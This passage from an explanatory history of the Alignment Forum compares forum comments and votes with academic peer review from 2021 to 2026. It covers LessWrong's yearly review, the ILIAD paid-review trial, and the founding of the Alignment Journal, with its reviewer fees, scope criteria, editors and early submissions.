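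Independent groups have also turned to separate websites when they want a large audience. In August 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year forecast of AI progress, as an ordinary post. In 2025 his group, the AI Futures Project, published its scenario *AI 2027* on a dedicated website that Lightcone designed. Lightcone says that people have viewed it more than nine million times, and doubts that the scenario would have reached so many without the design. It claims about 30% of the credit for the scenario's impact.

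Formal publication also grew, with major machine-learning conferences accepting more than a hundred times as many safety papers in 2026 as in 2019, when they accepted very few. These papers do not necessarily replace forum posts, since a researcher can write both.

Individual laboratory researchers still write directly for the two sites. Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, argued with LessWrong's moderators in 2026 about how to label his drafts, which suggests that he was still posting there. Major laboratory results probably now usually come out first on a company's site or as a paper, while the forum and LessWrong carry links, commentary and more informal writing. There is no reliable count of where laboratory work appears first, so any estimate of how often this happens rests on impression.

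Lightcone's own account is consistent with some such change. Lightcone wrote in its Manifund appeal that the vast majority of public thinking about existential risk from AI had taken place on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, "especially before 2022".

### What researchers say about it

Much of the testimony in the forum's favour comes from Lightcone's requests for money. *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* quotes what researchers said about more than a dozen posts. Kokotajlo called Hubinger's 2020 overview of 11 proposals for building safe AI his go-to reference for bringing people up to date. Adam Shimi, then at the start-up Conjecture, had made everyone he mentored study a post by Andrew Critch on how interactions among many AI systems could cause a disaster, although it had not convinced him. John Wentworth thought it possible that most people who entered the field in the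 year after April 2022 did so mainly because of Yudkowsky's post "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy".

Lightcone chose these quotations and did not include anyone who had found the forum useless. Most of them praise a particular post, which its author could have published on a blog. Rob Bensinger of MIRI described the site's own contribution more directly. He said in 2021 that LessWrong had made him more comfortable publishing dialogues that MIRI had previously kept private, and had made discussion of AI safety more open and less polished.

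Lightcone goes further and says that the vast majority of this work would not have been published without the forum. It has no count to support this, but it makes a good point about Alex Zhu's questions and answers on Christiano's research. Without the forum, Zhu might have put the same effort into understanding Christiano, but Yudkowsky would not have read the result and other researchers would not have seen Yudkowsky's reply.

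Some of the 22 people who answered the 2022 survey described how they used the forum from week to week. One would jot down ideas from conversations, expand them into notes and turn the best into an Alignment Forum post. Writing for readers exposed gaps in the argument, and somebody else might then develop the idea further. Theorists generally listed reading and commenting on the forum as part of their work. Interpretability researchers spent far more of their time on code, as much as three-quarters in one case.

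Several respondents already had too much to read. One worried that AI writing tools would make forum posts so easy to produce that readers would overlook good ideas from newcomers.

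## Forum discussion and academic peer review, 2021 to 2026

Nobody checks everything that people write for the Alignment Forum. In most academic fields, a journal or conference asks a few specialists to review each paper before publishing it. The forum's founders expected open discussion to evaluate research better than this kind of review does.

### What comments and votes can do

The forum's clearest advantage over peer review is speed. A member's post appears at once, and a reader can point out a mistake the same day. One researcher, commenting on the LessWrong post *Review AI Alignment posts*, estimated that a good wait at peer-reviewed venues is about four months. The researcher added that few reviewers there know alignment, so their reviews are often poor and focus on distractions.

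Forum readers also choose what they comment on. The founders of the Alignment Journal, a new peer-reviewed journal meant to improve on the forum, concede that this is a major advantage because people review best when the work interests them.

The drawback is that nobody has to comment. The journal's founders consider feedback on forums and preprints extremely uneven, with little deep expert review of anything except the most popular work. Universities treat such review as informal, so an expert who spends a day on a careful comment gets little credit for it.

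Votes are quicker to give than reviews and carry less information. A critic in the discussion under *Review AI Alignment posts* complained that people usually upvote a post before reading past the title, and that most posts lose their readers within days, whereas citations to a good paper build up over time. The critic also objected that research posts often cite little or no earlier work, which they considered unthinkable in physics or biology, and proposed ranking posts by structured reviews and by how many other posts link to them. A member of the forum's team agreed that things weren't working that well and admitted neglecting the forum's design, but had quite different criticisms.

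Outsiders easily miss work that exists only as a post, and people who catalogue the field from its papers tend to miss it. An author can also write a paper, but that takes training. According to one commenter, writing papers for machine-learning conferences is one of the main things doctoral students learn in their first year or two. An independent researcher in the same discussion wished for someone who could teach it.

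### The argument for conventional peer review

In late 2022 a doctoral student working on AI safety at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute argued that comments and upvotes on the Alignment Forum do not amount to serious peer review. His main argument was that nearly every academic discipline has adopted peer review and governments rely on it when they can, so a small community should be slow to believe that it has found something better. He used "peer review" broadly, counting physicists' acceptance of general relativity as an example because the people competent to judge the theory had come to agree on it.

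He also suggested why forum discussion might fall short. Many commenters are not experts, and they cannot block a post, so authors have less reason to take their objections seriously. If an author and a critic are still arguing six replies down, the post stands and almost nobody reads the argument. He thought the community took for granted several claims it had never defended to outsiders' satisfaction. He said he did not know which of these differences mattered.

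One of his examples was the belief that a sufficiently advanced AI trained to imitate people would probably kill everyone. He knew of peer-reviewed work, including his own, that defended a similar claim about systems trained by reward, but he knew of none that did so for imitation. He thought the claim about imitation was probably false. In his account, a post makes an idea seem worth looking into, and the discussion that follows makes it seem plausible. Researchers then start building on it before anyone has argued for it rigorously.

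Convention is weak evidence in this field, because most conventional opinion dismissed its central concern for years. His answer was that investigating a claim is different from accepting it, so researchers should read unreviewed work and turn the best of it into papers, while policymakers and funders should rely on what has passed review. That is sensible advice for a policymaker who cannot judge the arguments, but a funder who followed it strictly would miss much of the field's theory, which is mostly on the forum.

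A commenter in another discussion preferred supporting research institutions with different cultures to making academic publication a condition of funding. The commenter also doubted that funders should rely on online discussion. Such discussion may work as well as it does partly because no money depends on it, and tying grants to it could make it political.

The student had a better answer to the complaint that ordinary reviewers would not understand alignment research. A venue backed by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a major academic society, had accepted his paper arguing that advanced AI would probably cause human extinction under certain conditions. One acceptance shows that outside reviewers can take such an argument seriously, but not how often they do.

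A leading theory conference had also accepted his proof that a particular kind of agent reaches at least human-level intelligence without trying to kill everyone, provided the designer sets one parameter high enough. His forum post about the result got 22 upvotes and one comment, and he thought the lack of interest was a serious mistake. The most popular reply to his essay disputed part of this account, and he said the reply contained obvious errors. Whatever the theorem's importance, the conference could assign people to read the paper, while the forum depends on people choosing to read a post.

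### The 2021 proposal for a journal

In 2021, a researcher with the same complaint about feedback proposed a journal of AI alignment. The researcher argued that people who published only on arXiv or the Alignment Forum could find it very hard to get deep feedback, and that the forum was not especially open to new ideas.

A commenter with several physics publications doubted both points. They said the only useful thing a journal reviewer had ever told them was that an equation contained a typo, and that the other reports had been gatekeeping. They also doubted that a journal would have a lower bar than the forum. They said posting on the forum was a bit scary, but mainly because it was so public, and that if the forum really was unwelcoming, perhaps the community should fix that.

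About a year later, the proposer replied with the narrower claim that the forum had a certain style of research, so someone who read nothing else would miss work from CHAI and others who shared little there. This claim about a gap in coverage is easier to defend than the original charge.

The physicist had meanwhile become more sympathetic to peer review. People had told the physicist that it sometimes worked well, and a request to review a particular piece might motivate more effort than a public post or talk would. The second point is the most practical argument in the exchange for a journal, because it holds even if academics judge alignment research no better than forum readers do.

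The idea came up repeatedly, but no journal resulted. A commenter in the later discussion had talked to a few people with plans for a journal or conference, but they had mostly been busy with other things and unsure how to do it well.

### Reviewing old posts on LessWrong

LessWrong already had its own review process. Each year its users vote on which older posts deserve attention, write reviews of them and vote again. Forum posts are eligible because they are also on LessWrong.

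For the round covering 2021, the forum's team tried to use this process as a test for a proper alignment review. Many researchers had told the team that the field needed one, but the team had hesitated to create anything official because alignment had few shared standards of quality and nobody had the time to run it well. *Review AI Alignment posts* instead invited the researchers who wanted more review to write reviews.

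Users had nominated 88 alignment posts. Forum voters' early favourites included "Eliciting Latent Knowledge", on how to get an AI system to report what it knows, and "Finite Factored Sets", a mathematical framework by Scott Garrabrant. The team expected people to read the leading posts for years and perhaps base new research on them, so errors could cause serious problems.

Rohin Shah, one of the people named in the post, replied that his opinion was mixed. He had often complained that alignment writing was confused or stated points without arguing for them. But he did not expect reviewers to have better judgement than the authors. He predicted that they would return to old disagreements about whether a line of research was worth pursuing and say little about the details. He thought that comments on the two sites already had this weakness, and that the typical commenter did not know enough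 machine learning to judge the details of a paper. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research took the same view of a forum review.

Shah's judgement deserves weight because he had spent years summarising the field and helping to choose what the forum promoted. He said that academic reviewers usually discuss a paper's importance briefly and spend most of their effort on the details. He valued this because readers can tell how far to trust a result once someone else has checked the evidence and marked where it is stronger or weaker than it looks.

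Another commenter pointed out that reviewers can be useful without being better than authors if they make different mistakes. Shah accepted the point but still did not expect reviewers to catch much. Someone else called his position self-defeating, arguing that he and Shlegeris presumably trusted their own judgement over that of the writers who frustrated them, so they could write good reviews themselves.

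Shah answered that he did write reviews and had posted several technical ones as comments in the previous six months, though he guessed that they were of little use to anyone except the authors. He gave most of his feedback privately to people who had written papers. Publishing it would take perhaps ten times as much work, since he would have to explain himself to readers with very different backgrounds and would hold himself to a higher standard. His answer suggests that much of the field's best criticism never becomes public, and that appealing for volunteers does not reduce the work of publishing it.

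The yearly review also comes late for this purpose. Shah's critic thought that detailed reviews were probably most useful soon after publication and that looking back two years later suited broader questions.

One participant was already considering a well-funded journal that would pay for careful reviews. Editors would reject unsuitable papers within a week, and the first reviews would arrive within two weeks. Another participant feared that a separate journal would divide researchers' attention, and wanted instead to pay people to review work on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum.

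### The Alignment Journal

The organisers of ILIAD, a conference series on alignment theory, tried paid review on a small scale first. *Proceedings of ILIAD* (2025) describes a conference journal meant to bridge the gap between the Alignment Forum and academia. Its first issue had nine workshop papers. For the second, tied to a conference in August 2025, the organisers offered $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one. One reviewer of each accepted paper could earn another $100 by writing a summary for readers. The total came to about $850 a paper.

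Reviewers sent their first reports promptly but were slow to answer authors after the conference. The trial is weak evidence that payment works, because the conference deadline may explain the prompt reports, and by April 2026 the organisers had neither paid the reviewers nor asked them about the scheme.

In early 2026, *An Alignment Journal* (2026) announced a larger project, a peer-reviewed journal for foundational research. Its managing editors were Jess Riedel, a senior research scientist at NTT Research, and Dan MacKinlay, formerly of Australia's national science agency. They wanted work that needs more rigorous assessment than a blog post gets but has little chance of acceptance at a machine-learning conference, for example because it does not improve a standard benchmark score.

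The journal hoped to connect LessWrong with the wider group of researchers who might publish in it, but one reader objected that the announcement seemed to address only LessWrong. The reader cited phrases such as "core bet", "friction that kills speed" and "credibly status-accruing", and suggested a separate version for academics. The editors replied that this was just how they tended to talk, and promised more conventional wording.

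#### Paying reviewers and publishing their views

In April the managing editors and their colleagues published provisional fees. A reviewer would get $100 plus $20 a page, doubled for an excellent report, and another $100 for each week the report arrived before a four-week deadline. Writing the summary for readers would earn $300. A standard review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would pay $600. The editors thought an average of about $3,000 a paper was reasonable, given that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce.

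The editors also recognised that reviewers might suspect them of paying more for favourable reports, and that other academics might see the payments as a way for researchers to pocket charitable money. Some government employees cannot accept fees, so the journal would let them send the money to a nonprofit. The editors said they would change or drop the payments if the effects were bad.

Reviewers stay anonymous while they discuss a paper with its authors. If the journal accepts the paper, the reviewers' names become public by default. The editors hoped this would keep the discussion frank and still give reviewers credit.

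The summary, at first called a reviewer abstract, appears beside the authors' abstract. In one to three paragraphs, it describes the paper's contributions, its weaknesses and who should read it. Authors do not have to agree with it, and they may withdraw the paper if they cannot get it changed.

One of the good examples from the ILIAD trial is Daniel Herrmann's review of a paper by Abram Demski, who co-wrote the launch sequence *Embedded Agency*. The paper examined when an agent that follows a certain decision theory would choose not to modify itself. Herrmann explained its two main results and warned that they relied on strong assumptions. He wrote that readers hoping for new mathematics "may find the proofs anticlimactic", but recommended the paper to people interested in how to evaluate decision theories. Readers could not learn any of this from a score based on forum votes. The journal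 lists submissions publicly during review, but readers will not get such an account of a rejected paper.

Researchers can use that list to volunteer as reviewers, which borrows one of the forum's strengths. The editors still decide who is qualified and plan to draw heavily on neighbouring disciplines.

#### Automation and scope

The announcement proposed using language models to flag errors that a machine can check, find reviewers and check reviewers' comments against the paper. By April the team was testing AI recommendations of reviewers, with promising results. Reviewers may also receive a report from a specialised AI service, probably only after submitting their own so that it does not influence them. Authors and reviewers may use AI freely but remain responsible for the result. LessWrong, by contrast, requires a label on AI-written text.

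The Alignment Journal's scope is narrower than the forum's. In September the journal published three criteria: a paper must be correct, it must deepen understanding of intelligent systems, and it should be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now. Its main claim must still matter without any particular model, dataset or benchmark. Theorems, failed approaches with a clear reason for the failure, and "a conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong" all qualify.

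Editors will decline most benchmark papers without review, along with research agendas that lack a strong technical or conceptual contribution. They will also decline interpretability papers that report what someone found inside a model without a formal claim about what such findings can establish. Much of what researchers post on the forum would not meet these criteria, so the journal could replace the forum for only a small part of the field. Authors must also normally have put the paper on a recognised preprint server, and the list of acceptable servers does not include the Alignment Forum.

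#### Who runs it

Eight senior editors make the scholarly decisions and hear appeals. They include Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT, the neuroscientist Andrew Saxe of University College London, Benjamin Van Roy of Stanford and Google DeepMind, and Vanessa Kosoy, a former research associate at MIRI. The seven advisers include Paul Christiano, Victoria Krakovna, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, and Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026 and works on AI safety at OpenAI.

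Some of these people belong to the circle that built up the forum, but others became known for their work in established academic fields. This mix should make it harder for one group to both write and judge the papers. An adviser can agree to serve as an ombudsman who hears complaints against the editors, whereas the forum's FAQ lists nobody to appeal to.

The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund paid for the journal's first year, with additional support from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. NTT Research, Riedel's employer, provided in-kind support. The journal plans to become an independent nonprofit.

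#### Progress by late 2026

The editors originally hoped to take submissions from April at the earliest, and eventually to publish each paper about a month after receiving it. In September they were still inviting selected authors to submit. On 22 October, MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* that anyone could submit.

The home page of the Alignment Journal then listed four papers under review and no published ones. One, "Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment", gives a mathematical treatment of an old LessWrong concern, that an AI which pursues a slightly wrong version of human values could cause a catastrophe. The Oxford student had recommended turning forum ideas into reviewed papers in this way. The paper still had neither of the two reviewers it needed. Of the other three papers, one had no reviewers, one had one of two, and one had two of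 three. Reviewers get about four weeks for a first report and then discuss the paper with its authors, so the journal was unlikely to publish anything before December.
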